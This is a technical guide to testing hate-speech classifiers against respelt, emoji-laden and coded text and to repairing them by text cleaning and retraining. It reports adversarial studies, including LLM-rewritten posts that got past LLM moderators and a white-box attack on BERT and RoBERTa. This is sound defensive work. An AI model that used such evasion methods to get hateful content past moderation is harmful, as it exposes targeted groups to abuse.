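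These innocent uses become more common as a code spreads. When the word for processed food appeared almost only on extremist forums, its use was strong grounds for suspicion. Now that wellness creators use it for junk food, it is much weaker evidence of the writer's views. The Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, also notes that mainstream users often give terms from 4chan a different meaning. An operator who waits until a code is famous to blocklist it may therefore do so just as most of its uses stop being hateful.

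### Codes as a sign of membership

People seem to use codes for more than getting past filters. Users of 4chan's /pol/ can post slurs openly, yet they kept writing the company names after the first burst died down in late September 2016. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* found no discernible change in how often users wrote the two slurs that the names were supposed to replace, so the code added to the board's vocabulary.

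Writers use a shared code to show other members that they belong. In Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, 87 terms serve only to signal something about the speaker in this way, and such signals need not be hateful. They discuss the phrase "wonder-working power", which quietly identifies a politician as an evangelical Christian. ADL notes that some coded posts are meant to strengthen views that readers already hold rather than to win anyone over.

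Codes can also bring in new members. In the TikTok comments that Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read, some users taught others what the codes meant and how to use them correctly. According to VOX-Pol, people enjoy inventing ever more absurd versions of the hollow-earth meme that outsiders can't follow. Removing such posts may limit how many people see them, but users would still enjoy the codes and feel that they belong even if TikTok had no filter.

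A moderator who finds a coded word therefore can't assume that the writer was trying to avoid detection. The post can be just as hateful even if they weren't.

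## Testing a classifier against altered and coded text

To find out how often altered or coded text gets past a classifier, an operator needs several hundred hateful texts in both plain and altered versions, harmless texts for comparison, and people to check that the altered versions still make sense.

### Preparing the texts

Before testing a classifier, the operator needs a written policy on which texts it should flag. The labels in published test sets may not fit that policy. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of people for belonging to one, so it labels "You make me sick" and "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful. If a site bans all insults, its classifier should flag both, but under HateCheck's labels these correct decisions would count as false positives.

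Once the policy is settled, the operator can collect plain hateful texts from published sets and change the labels where necessary. Posts that the site's own moderators have removed are also valuable, because the made-up sentences in many test sets don't sound much like real users.

Each plain text then needs an altered version that differs in only one way, so that any change in the score has only one possible cause. Published sets contain many such pairs. For an altered post from the site's own records, a moderator can write out the plain version. The operator should choose all the altered versions before scoring any of them. If someone tries several respellings and keeps the one with the lowest score, the result shows what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than how a typical altered post would score.

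A classifier could pass a test made up entirely of hateful texts by flagging everything, so the test also needs harmless texts that look similar. "These instructions are id1ot-proof" can be paired with "You are an id1ot", and a sentence about a real lighthouse's opening hours with one that uses "lighthouse" as a coded insult. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective flagged 94% of threats against a group when an emoji replaced the violent verb. But Perspective still flagged 80% of the sentences when the emoji was a friendly one. It seems to have reacted to the name of the group and largely ignored the emoji.

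### Checking the meaning with readers

Before the classifier scores the altered texts, human reviewers have to confirm that the texts still break the policy. Reviewers should see each altered text on its own and say what they think it means, because someone who has just read the plain version can read almost any respelling. For coded terms, at least some of the reviewers need to know the code.

For HateCheck, five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 sentences, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. Röttger and colleagues dropped the other 22, along with every sentence built from the same templates, which left 3,728. Agreement was high because the researchers wrote the sentences to be unambiguous. An operator who tests with real posts should expect annotators to disagree more often, and should expect to discard more of the posts.

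Software can reduce the work for human readers but can't replace them. In a sample of 200 texts that had passed all of Zhu and colleagues' automatic checks, readers judged about 6% non-toxic and 14% unlike anything a person would write.

### Calculating the evasion rate

The test should use the same classifier version, cleaning steps and threshold that the site uses for live posts. Röttger et al. and Kirk et al. both counted a text as flagged if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or higher. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would flag fewer of the same texts, so it can't assume their results apply to it.

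The evasion rate is the share of hateful texts, flagged in plain form, that fall below the threshold once altered while readers still understand them:

evasion rate = understood altered texts below the threshold / all understood altered texts

Both counts include only pairs in which the classifier flagged the plain version. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 450 plain hateful texts, and the operator tests an altered version of each.

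| Altered versions | Number | Below the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 175 | 39% |
| Readers understood | 380 | 133 | 35% |
| Readers did not understand | 70 | 42 | 60% |

The evasion rate is 35%. The 42 unreadable texts that scored below the threshold are not evasions, because nobody would have understood them. The operator should also leave the unreadable texts out of the total. Dividing 133 by 450 would give 30%, which makes the classifier look better only because the total includes texts too garbled to test it.

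Another 380 texts would give a slightly different result. For a rate p from n texts, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 35% plus or minus 4.8 percentage points, or about 30% to 40%. The formula assumes that the texts are independent of each other. Ten respellings of one sentence provide less information than ten different sentences, so a test with many near-copies has a wider true interval. The interval also doesn't cover the risk that the test texts differ from what people post on the site.

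HateCheck's results for SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, show why a test of respelling should count only sentences the classifier flagged before they were altered. SiftNinja caught only 16.2% of hateful sentences with digits or symbols in place of letters and 7.9% of plainly spelt sentences expressing strong hatred. Because it missed hateful text of every kind, the low figure for respelt sentences doesn't show that the respelling made any difference.

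Another useful measure is the average score drop, which is the plain score minus the altered score, averaged over all the pairs that readers understood. With a threshold of 0.8, a text that falls from 0.99 to 0.85 stays flagged despite a drop of 0.14, while one that falls from 0.82 to 0.78 evades detection with a drop of 0.04. The evasion rate shows what happens at the current threshold. A large average drop is a sign that many texts may be close to getting through, even if few do so yet.

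### Reporting by type of change and by group

To know what to repair, the operator needs a separate evasion rate for each type of change. The table below divides the same 380 pairs by type of change and adds 50 harmless texts of each type. All the figures are again invented.

| Change | Understood pairs | Below the threshold | Evasion rate | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 80 | 12 | 15% | 1 of 50 |
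| Misspelling | 100 | 25 | 25% | 9 of 50 |
| Rewording | 80 | 36 | 45% | 4 of 50 |
| Padding | 60 | 18 | 30% | 2 of 50 |
| Coded terms | 60 | 42 | 70% | 1 of 50 |
| Total | 380 | 133 | 35% | 17 of 250 |

This classifier recognizes few of the coded terms, so it misses most of the hateful uses and rarely flags the harmless ones. It handles misspelt hate better, but it also flags 18% of harmless misspelt texts, perhaps because its training linked odd spelling to abuse. The total of 35% depends on the mix of changes. The same classifier would have a higher total on a test with more coded terms, so totals from tests with different mixes aren't comparable.

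Testers should also break down results by targeted group. Röttger and colleagues tested a version of BERT on sentences that were identical except for the group they named. It classified 69% to 74% correctly for six of the groups, but only 35% for women. The overall average of 66% would not have shown this gap.

Testers should report missed hate and false positives separately for each group, because a classifier can do badly on both. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the five commercial services were especially likely to miss implicit hate against LGBTQ+ people and also wrongly flagged harmless content about them.

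Smaller categories have wider intervals. For the 60 coded terms in the table, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 82%. Splitting these by seven targeted groups would leave eight or nine texts per group, too few to show any but the largest differences. Reporting types and groups separately is usually enough. An operator who needs to estimate the rate for a particular combination of type and group to within five percentage points should plan for about 350 pairs of that kind.

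### What HateCheck, HatemojiCheck and NoisyHate cover

HateCheck, a set of 29 tests, is a good starting point for English. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and five of these cover altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences, including denials of hateful claims and replies that quote hate to condemn it. The table shows the share of sentences in the spelling tests that Perspective and two versions of BERT caught.

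| Change | Sentences | Perspective | BERT, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 133 | 88.7% | 58.6% and 69.9% |
| Letters missing | 140 | 74.3% | 47.9% and 59.3% |
| Spaces between words missing | 141 | 80.1% | 51.1% and 68.1% |
| Spaces added inside words | 173 | 74.0% | 37.6% and 43.9% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 173 | 68.2% | 43.9% and 48.0% |

When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, it caught 98.6% of plainly spelt sentences expressing strong hatred, so altered spelling was clearly a weakness. But it correctly passed only 15.6% of harmless sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, and 3.8% of those that negated a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die".

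HateCheck's five spelling tests contain only hateful sentences, so a classifier that flagged every misspelt sentence would get full marks on all of them. An operator has to add harmless misspelt sentences to rule this out. HateCheck also has no emoji, conversations or images, and its general wording doesn't reflect the slang of any particular site. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness.

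*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests for most languages and 25 for Mandarin. It adapts the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. It omits tests of reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

Kirk and colleagues built HatemojiCheck to test classifiers on text with emoji, using 3,930 short English texts, of which 2,126 are original hateful texts and 1,804 are variants with small changes. Some variants replace the emoji with words, so the emoji and plain versions of a statement can be compared. Perspective flagged 98% of hateful sentences that named the group in words, but only 14% when an emoji stood for the group. At least 84 of every 98 flagged sentences therefore fell below the threshold with the emoji, an evasion rate of about 86%. When emoji replaced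 both the group and another key word, Perspective flagged none of the 288 texts.

Other variants make the statement harmless by changing the target or reversing the sentiment, so HatemojiCheck, unlike HateCheck, can reveal whether a classifier flags every disguised word. But it covers only six targeted groups and a small share of all emoji. Most of its emoji stand for what they depict or for a familiar feeling, so good results are little evidence that a classifier can handle private codes such as the juice box. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people use emoji differently across cultures.

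Researchers wrote the sentences in HateCheck and HatemojiCheck themselves. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) instead uses misspellings collected from real users and verified by people. These misspellings differ in character from those in earlier software-generated sets, which don't capture all the traits of human ones. A classifier that copes well with software-generated misspellings may therefore still struggle with real ones.

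NoisyHate is about modified toxic words, so an operator still has to test harmless misspellings, rewording, padding and coded terms separately.

| Test set | Best use | What the operator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Spelling changes, and harmless sentences that resemble hate | Harmless misspelt texts, emoji, coded terms, conversations |
| HatemojiCheck | Emoji in place of words or letters | Other groups and languages, emoji with private meanings |
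| NoisyHate | Misspellings that real users wrote | Harmless misspelt texts, rewording, padding, coded terms |

None of the three sets focuses on invisible characters or coded terms. To test coded terms, an operator could insert them into HateCheck's templates, as Mendelsohn and colleagues did with dog whistles, but would need readers to confirm that each sentence still makes sense.

### Why fixed tests age

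A test set from 2020 can't contain a code that forum users invented in 2025. A test also becomes less informative once it is published, because developers can train their classifiers on its sentences or similar ones. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the tests a classifier fails. This may improve the classifier, but a high score on HateCheck afterwards is weaker evidence that the classifier can handle new texts.

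*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models that do well on fixed tests also handle changing language well. It ranked 20 models on four fixed tests, including HateCheck, and on two tests of its own. One used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and averaged each model's F1 score over the years. The other used 341 sentence pairs to measure how often a model changed its classification when a recent word replaced an older expression with the same meaning.

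Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. A low figure isn't always good, because some models gave every sentence the same label and so never changed their verdict. Many of the new words, such as "doomscrolling", had nothing to do with hate, so the experiment measures sensitivity to new vocabulary in general.

The researchers then compared how the tests ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order. The correlations between the fixed tests and the two new ones ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, while the fixed tests had an average correlation of 0.36 with each other. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed tests do not reliably show how models handle changing language.

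The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. All eight of the 90% intervals include zero, and two of them extend above 0.3. The interval for HateCheck and the new-word test runs from −0.44 to 0.32. Reddit posts also differ from the sentences in HateCheck in many ways besides their age. Still, the results show that an operator shouldn't assume that the model with the best HateCheck score will be the best one on live posts.

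GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, mostly because hateful posts became rarer in the sample, which lowers precision even if a model is just as good at recognising them. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything as harmless, yet its F1 for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's F1 scores correspond to a recall of about 81% in both years. For Perspective, the same calculation gives a recall of about 35% in 2017 and 34% in 2022.

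An operator who repeats a test every year can make the same mistake. The operator should report recall and the false positive rate separately, since neither depends directly on how common hate is in the sample. It also makes sense to keep one fixed test set for comparing versions of the classifier and to add a new set every few months from recent moderation decisions. The new texts should stay out of the training data until the operator has finished testing with them.

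### A test that adapts to the classifier

Even a fresh set of texts is static, meaning it stays the same whatever the classifier does. An adaptive test changes the texts in response to the classifier, much as a writer might revise a rejected post.

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive test with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. They counted a rewritten text only if it passed the moderator and its harmful meaning was still recognisable. Across seven leading LLM moderators, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten texts met both conditions, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1.

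The average for abusive content was 62.5%, and GPT-5.5 was lowest at 46.8%. This category is the most relevant to hate speech, but it had only 1,001 posts, and not all abuse is hateful. The other posts were advertising, gambling and fraud, pornography, and spam, so the overall figure of 80.3% is weak evidence about hate speech.

These percentages include posts that the moderators would have missed anyway, so they aren't evasion rates. Every post in the collection had got past a platform's moderation before a user reported it. Without any further rewriting, the seven LLM moderators missed an average of 38.4% of the posts and flagged the other 61.6%. The average missed rose to 80.3% after rewriting, so the rewriting must have got at least 68% of the flagged posts through. The originals were already disguised, though, so this figure doesn't compare plain with altered text.

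A language model assessed whether the meaning was still recognisable. To check its labels, people read 438 rewritten texts that had passed a moderator. They agreed with the model on 228 of the 272 texts it had labelled still harmful (83.8%). They also found harm in 128 of the other 166, so the model identified only 64.0% of the texts that people considered harmful. Jian and colleagues therefore call their metric a conservative lower bound, but about one in six of the successes it counts may not be real. If the model's error rates in this sample hold for the full results, the true average is between 67% and 82%.

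The result of an adaptive test also depends on who or what rewrites the text. When the researchers used two other models to do the rewriting, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with one and to 12.3% with the other, which refused many of the requests. When they took texts written to pass one moderator and gave them to another, between 49% and 55% still passed and kept their meaning. A site therefore can't assume it is safe just because nobody has studied its particular model.

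The test had no harmless posts, so it can't show whether the moderators with lower figures recognised harm better or simply flagged more of everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which need their own tests. But the jump from 38.4% to 80.3% on the same posts and moderators suggests that a static test can greatly underestimate how often a persistent writer can evade moderation.

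### Signs of a bad test

Operators often have to judge a test that a vendor or researcher has already run. Several signs should make them doubt the result:

- The test counts an unreadable text as a success for the attacker, or relies on a language model to judge readability without checking a sample with people.
- It has no harmless texts. Detoxify missed less than half as many of Zhu and colleagues' altered toxic Wikipedia comments as Llama Guard did, but it also flagged 81% of their altered harmless ones.
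- Nobody scored the plain versions, so it's impossible to tell whether the alterations made any difference.
- The testers kept only the alterations that lowered the score most, but present the result as typical.
- They chose the threshold after seeing the results, or used one that the site would never use because of the false positives it would cause.
- The report gives percentages without the number of texts. An evasion rate of 50% could mean 200 texts out of 400 or two out of four.
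- A few templates produced most of the sentences, but the report treats each sentence as independent.
- The report doesn't give the classifier's version and the date of the test, so nobody can tell whether the result applies to the classifier now in use.

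## Cleaning the text and retraining the classifier

If a test shows that the classifier misses respelt insults, the operator can clean the text before it is scored or retrain the classifier. Cleaning is easier and works with any classifier, including one that runs on a vendor's servers. Retraining takes longer but can also help with padding and rewording, where there is no altered spelling to correct.

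### Cleaning in five steps

The table shows how cleaning restores "idiot" from a version with far more disguises than most writers would use. The first letter is a full-width "i", a wide form from East Asian typesetting. The three "о"s are Cyrillic, and an invisible character follows the "d".

| Step | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | ｉ d 1 ооо t |
| Standard Unicode form | The full-width "ｉ" becomes an ordinary "i" | i d 1 ооо t |
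| Look-alike characters | The Cyrillic letters become Latin ones, and "1" becomes "l" | i d l ooo t |
| Invisible characters | The character after "d" disappears | i d l ooo t |
| Repeated letters and spacing | "ooo" becomes "o", and the single letters join up | idlot |
| Spelling | "l" becomes "i" | idiot |

The first step is necessary because Unicode often has several codes for the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. Two of them, NFC and NFD, merge only characters that should always look the same, such as "Ç" stored as a single character and "Ç" stored as a "C" with a separate cedilla. The example needs one of the other two, NFKC or NFKD, which also merge characters that look different but have the same basic identity, such as full-width and ordinary letters.

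The Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they erase distinctions that can matter, such as by turning 2⁵ into 25. None of the four forms changes plain English letters, digits or punctuation, so this step leaves "id1ot" unchanged.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a table that assigns each look-alike character a prototype, such as the Latin "c" for the Cyrillic "с". To compare two strings, software splits accented letters into letter and accent, drops invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype, and splits accents again. If the results match, the strings look alike. The Consortium designed this method for identifiers such as usernames and web addresses, and says the results aren't meant for display. The prototype of the digit "1" is the letter "l", so the example becomes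 "idlot" before it becomes "idiot".

This table doesn't cover most stylised spelling. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Augment our AntiSpoof normalization data with Unicode/CLDR data* (2014), a discussion among developers of Wikipedia's software, one developer pointed out that the Unicode data covers only very close similarities. It doesn't match "5" or "$" with "S", so it couldn't replace Wikipedia's own table. An operator needs a second table for such substitutions, which should list both "i" and "l" as possible readings of "1". The spelling step can then choose between them.

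The order of the first two steps can matter. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found 31 characters that the two steps convert differently. For instance, one step may change a decorative zero to a digit, while the other changes it to the letter "o". An operator should therefore use the same order in testing and on live posts.

A reasonable rule for repeated letters is to shorten a run of three or more to two if that gives a dictionary word, and otherwise to one. "Goood" then becomes "good" and "sooo" becomes "so". When spaces separate the letters of a word, software can join runs of single letters and leave other spaces alone, though it will sometimes attach a neighbouring "a" or "I" to the word.

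Wikipedia's edit filters can go further, using a function that replaces look-alike characters, then removes doubled letters, special characters and finally all spaces, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. This suits a search for listed words, but removing spaces can disable a word-based classifier, as it did in Gröndahl and colleagues' tests.

Spelling repair needs the most caution because it involves guessing. It should leave alone any word that appears in a dictionary or a list of names, and change other words only when one match is clearly the closest.

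### Errors that cleaning causes

Cleaning can create insults that nobody wrote. If software removes all the spaces from "Did I otherwise cause offence?", the result contains "idiot". A spelling tool without a list of names may change the surname Moran to "moron". Some tools also strip accents. *A tool for parsing traffic on the jetstream*, a small moderation program, does this before checking for forbidden words. In Spanish, this turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a filter may flag people for swearing when they mention their age.

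Cleaning rules that suit English can corrupt text in other scripts. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator reported that Wikipedia's cleaning function treated an Arabic letter as equivalent to a Latin "E". A filter for suspicious mixtures of the two alphabets would therefore flag an ordinary word in Arabic script.

Deleting all invisible characters also causes errors, because some languages need them. According to the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word meaning "a letter" becomes "names of" without its invisible character. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" becomes incorrect, and the name of Sri Lanka in Sinhala no longer looks acceptable.

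Removing invisible characters can also break emoji. The Unicode Consortium's emoji standard uses an invisible joiner to build one picture from several. A pirate flag, for example, is a black flag joined to a skull and crossbones. Without the joiner, the two appear separately, and a classifier might label the harmless flag as a threat. Software can avoid most of this damage by removing joiners between Latin letters and keeping them inside emoji and in scripts that use them.

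Look-alike replacement is also safer if it applies only to words that mix alphabets. Under the Consortium's test, a word is mixed if no single script includes all its characters. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script, and Japanese counts as one script although it combines several. This rule leaves ordinary Russian and Japanese words unchanged, but it misses words made up entirely of look-alikes, such as "scope" written only in Cyrillic letters. A single Cyrillic word in an otherwise English sentence is a useful warning sign of such a substitution.

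Whatever cleaning rules a site uses, the cleaned text should be a working copy for the classifier. The site should publish the original and show it to moderators, since someone who appeals a decision needs an answer about the words they wrote.

### Scoring one version or both

An operator can score only the cleaned text, or score both the original and the cleaned text and send the post to a moderator when only one score is above the threshold. This example uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.8.

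| Original | Score | Cleaned text | Score | If the site scores only the cleaned text | If it scores both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an id1ot" | 0.30 | "You are an idiot" | 0.92 | Correctly flagged | Review |
| "Moran is wrong again" | 0.10 | "Moron is wrong again" | 0.88 | Wrongly flagged | Review |
| "You idjit" | 0.84 | "You digit" | 0.05 | Missed | Review |

"Idjit" is a dialect form of "idiot", and a spelling tool has wrongly changed it to "digit". A moderator who sees both the original and the cleaned text can resolve all three cases within seconds, whereas scoring only the cleaned text gets two of the three wrong.

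A comment needs a second score only if cleaning has changed it, which limits the extra work. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, cleaning changes 600 of them, and for 50 of those the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The forum then has to compute 600 more scores and review 50 more comments a day.

A site with few moderators could act directly on the cleaned score when the only change is replacing a Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word, since this rarely changes the meaning. Moderators could then compare the original and cleaned versions only when a post's score depends on spelling repair. Neither approach helps if both versions score low, as they would for most coded terms.

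### An early test with Perspective

Researchers proposed restoring text before scoring it soon after Perspective's release. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) took 24 comments from Perspective's website with scores above 0.6. Software produced 1,000 lightly disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised variants of each comment. It changed only the toxic words, replacing letters with symbols, inserting punctuation or spaces, and repeating letters. Before scoring, a filter compared each text with a list of toxic terms and restored the plain spelling of anything that resembled one.

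Without the filter, the average score was below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments when lightly disguised and 22 when heavily disguised. With the filter, the average returned to within 0.03 of the original score for 21 of the lightly disguised comments and 20 of the heavily disguised ones. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long with the filter, but the filter and Perspective were separate web services, and running them together might be faster.

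The test favoured the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano built the list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments, so it contained every word the filter had to find. The altered spellings also followed a scheme from Rojas–Galeano's earlier work on the same filtering method. The test included no harmless words that resemble the listed terms, so the results don't show how often the filter would change a name like Moran into an insult. An average near the original score also doesn't mean the filter restored every variant.

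They also tried to correct Perspective's errors on negated comments by deleting phrases such as "not idiots" before scoring. This lowered one comment's score from 0.86 to 0.25 and the scores of most of the 24 negated comments to below 0.5. But deletion would also remove the phrase from a sarcastic comment that meant the opposite.

### Ways to retrain

The simplest way to retrain the classifier is to add altered versions of comments that people have already labelled. Software changes some of the spellings and keeps the labels. This requires little beyond computing time, as long as readers can still understand the altered comments. The operator should alter harmless comments as well as abusive ones, or the classifier may learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse.

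A related method, adversarial training, changes the numbers inside the classifier instead of the letters. During training, the software calculates which small shift in the tokens' vectors would most increase the classifier's error, and then trains on the shifted vectors too. One common version, the fast gradient method (FGM), uses

x′ = x + ε g / ‖g‖

where x stands for the vectors, g is the direction in which the error grows fastest, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and ε sets the size of the shift. This needs no collection of disguised words, but it takes extra computation at every training step. The shifted vectors also needn't correspond to anything a person could type.

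Another option is a model that reads characters or bytes, as Perspective's newer model does. The operator has to replace the classifier, and the new model has to process longer inputs, because a word like "idiot" is five bytes but may be only one token in a word-based vocabulary. In Lees and colleagues' tests, the byte-level model still needed training on altered comments to regain its full performance on them, so an operator who switches models may have to do this training too.

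Each of these methods prepares a classifier for changes that resemble its training data. To test how far that preparation extends, Kang and colleagues used software to alter comments from a Jigsaw dataset in nine ways. Seven changed the insult itself: inserting symbols; repeating, swapping, or removing letters; replacing letters with look-alikes; masking letters with asterisks; and abbreviating. The other two added authoritative-sounding or distracting text around the comment.

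They trained a separate BERT classifier on each type of change and tested it on all nine. Each classifier did well on the type it was trained on but almost always did worse on the others, often no better than chance. This is probably because different changes leave different fragments, and padding leaves none.

### ContiGuard and continual updating

Kang and colleagues address this with ContiGuard, a BERT classifier that learns the nine types one after another, as a site might when new disguises appear. But training on a new type changes the internal numbers that store what the classifier learned about earlier types, so it may start to miss disguises it used to recognise.

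ContiGuard gets help from a large language model. The model has to work out how to uncover a post's possible meaning, explain why it chose that method, and then state the meaning and any signs of toxicity. BERT turns the post into a list of numbers, x, and the language model's reading into another, a. ContiGuard combines them as

f = (x + w a) / (1 + w)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how x and a differ. If w is 0, the classifier uses only the post. If w is 0.5, the reading counts for a third of the result, and even at the maximum of 1 it counts for half. The language model can therefore suggest that "id10t" means "idiot", but its reading never outweighs the post.

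To limit forgetting, ContiGuard stores a few representative examples of each earlier type and mixes them into later training. It also penalises the new version of the classifier for representing those examples very differently from the previous version. During training, ContiGuard also identifies internal features that push the "toxic" and "non-toxic" scores in the same direction. These features don't help separate the two classes, so ContiGuard trains them to be neutral.

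The table shows average accuracy after all nine types, across four different orders of arrival.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on each type in turn, with nothing to prevent forgetting | 78.3% |
| Best of eight other methods for continual learning | 81.0% |
| Training on all nine types together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's reading | 82.0% |
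| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |

Most of ContiGuard's advantage over the other continual methods comes from the language model. Without it, ContiGuard is only one point ahead of the best of them and about four points behind ordinary training on all the types at once. Ordinary training is simple with a dataset of this size. The nine types had 2,584 training examples each, or 23,256 in total, so an operator can keep them all and retrain from the beginning. Continual methods make more sense when the full dataset is too large to reuse or the operator can't keep old posts.

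Kang and colleagues also ran existing tools on the altered comments. Perspective had an average accuracy of 64.7% and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5%. ContiGuard's lead over these tools is weak evidence about their design, since it had trained on every type of change in the test and they presumably hadn't. The results by type of change are more useful, with Perspective's accuracy ranging from 77.2% on inserted symbols to 50.9% on abbreviations, which cleaning characters won't repair.

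Kang and colleagues tested ContiGuard on real misspellings from NoisyHate, where it beat the previous best result of 67.2 and did better than on software-made changes. This is encouraging because it had trained only on software-made changes, though Kang and colleagues think the real misspellings were milder. Training on only 20–60% of the data improved the NoisyHate results, perhaps because the classifier adapted less closely to extreme disguises.

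The method can work with less training data and computation. With 20% of the data, or about 517 examples per type, training took roughly nine minutes for each type. Leaving out the language model when scoring live posts let the system process about 220 texts a second, and its results on NoisyHate remained good. But this faster version retained less of its earlier training. In one example, it first detected a profanity disguised with look-alike characters, then missed it after later training on inserted symbols.

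In the main test, ContiGuard always trained on labelled examples of a new type of disguise before being tested on it. Its 86.5% accuracy therefore measures how well it learns disguises that people have already noticed, collected and labelled. On a real site, posts with a new disguise may get through until someone has done this.

### Switching off an attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repaired classifiers without retraining them by switching off attention heads, which means replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. A model such as RoBERTa processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens in the text and uses them to mix the tokens' vectors. In "You are an idiot", one head might add much of the vector for "idiot" to the vector for "You". The version of RoBERTa in this study has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

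The researchers attacked BERT and RoBERTa with software that had full access to each model. The software calculated which changes to the token vectors would most increase the model's error, then replaced words with ones whose vectors were close to the changed vectors. The researchers switched off each attention head in turn to see whether the model made fewer errors on the altered texts. The largest gain from switching off a single head was 70.4 percentage points, for RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments, from a starting point of almost zero.

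RoBERTa's starting accuracy was only 0.21% because the researchers measured it on comments they had selected because the attack had worked. They tried the attack on 7,400 comments, and it succeeded on 2,415 of them, or 32.6%. RoBERTa's accuracy on all 7,400 would have been much higher. The attack succeeded more often against the other classifiers, at rates of 61–69%.

For moderators, it matters more which errors the repair corrected. The attack made the classifier both miss toxic comments and flag harmless ones. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks must have made RoBERTa flag harmless comments.

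An appendix makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads and measured the improvement on sets with different shares of toxic texts. If the improvement is T for toxic texts and H for harmless ones, the improvement on a set with a toxic share of r is

improvement = r T + (1 − r) H

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments, the improvement was 87.1 points when 10% of the texts were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. Solving the two equations gives about 97 for H and almost 0 for T. The formula then predicts an improvement of 48.5 points when half the texts are toxic, and the measured improvement was 48.6. The table shows the same calculation for all four classifiers and the effect on unaltered toxic texts.

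| Classifier and data | Altered toxic texts corrected | Altered harmless texts corrected | Change in unaltered toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw comments | About 0% | 74% | 21 points more |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments | About 0% | 97% | 41 points more |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14% | 34% | 2 points more |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40% | 26% | 1 point fewer |

On Jigsaw's comments, the repair seems to have made the classifiers flag fewer comments of every kind. This fits Furniturewala and Zubiaga's conclusion that the heads in question mainly detect toxic text. The repair corrected almost no evasions, and it made RoBERTa miss about 41 more of every 100 plainly toxic comments. Overall accuracy on ordinary comments fell by only 0.6 points because few of them were toxic, so an operator who checked only that figure could install the repair and end up with a much weaker filter. The repair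 looks more useful on ToxiGen, especially for RoBERTa.

They also compared switching off two heads with retraining. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Method | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads switched off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Adversarial training (FGM) | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
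| Altered examples added to training | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Adding altered examples to the training data worked best on ToxiGen and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered texts. The pattern was the same for BERT, whose accuracy on altered texts was 45.3% after this training and 29.1% with two attention heads switched off. Nearly half of the altered ToxiGen texts for RoBERTa were toxic, so these results are better evidence about evasion than the results on Jigsaw's comments.

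Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw's comments. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered texts fell from 69.0% after the first pass through the training data to 12.4% after the second. The table gives the result from the best pass. An operator who trained for longer could end up with a much worse classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the drop to the classifier's heavy reliance on a single head.

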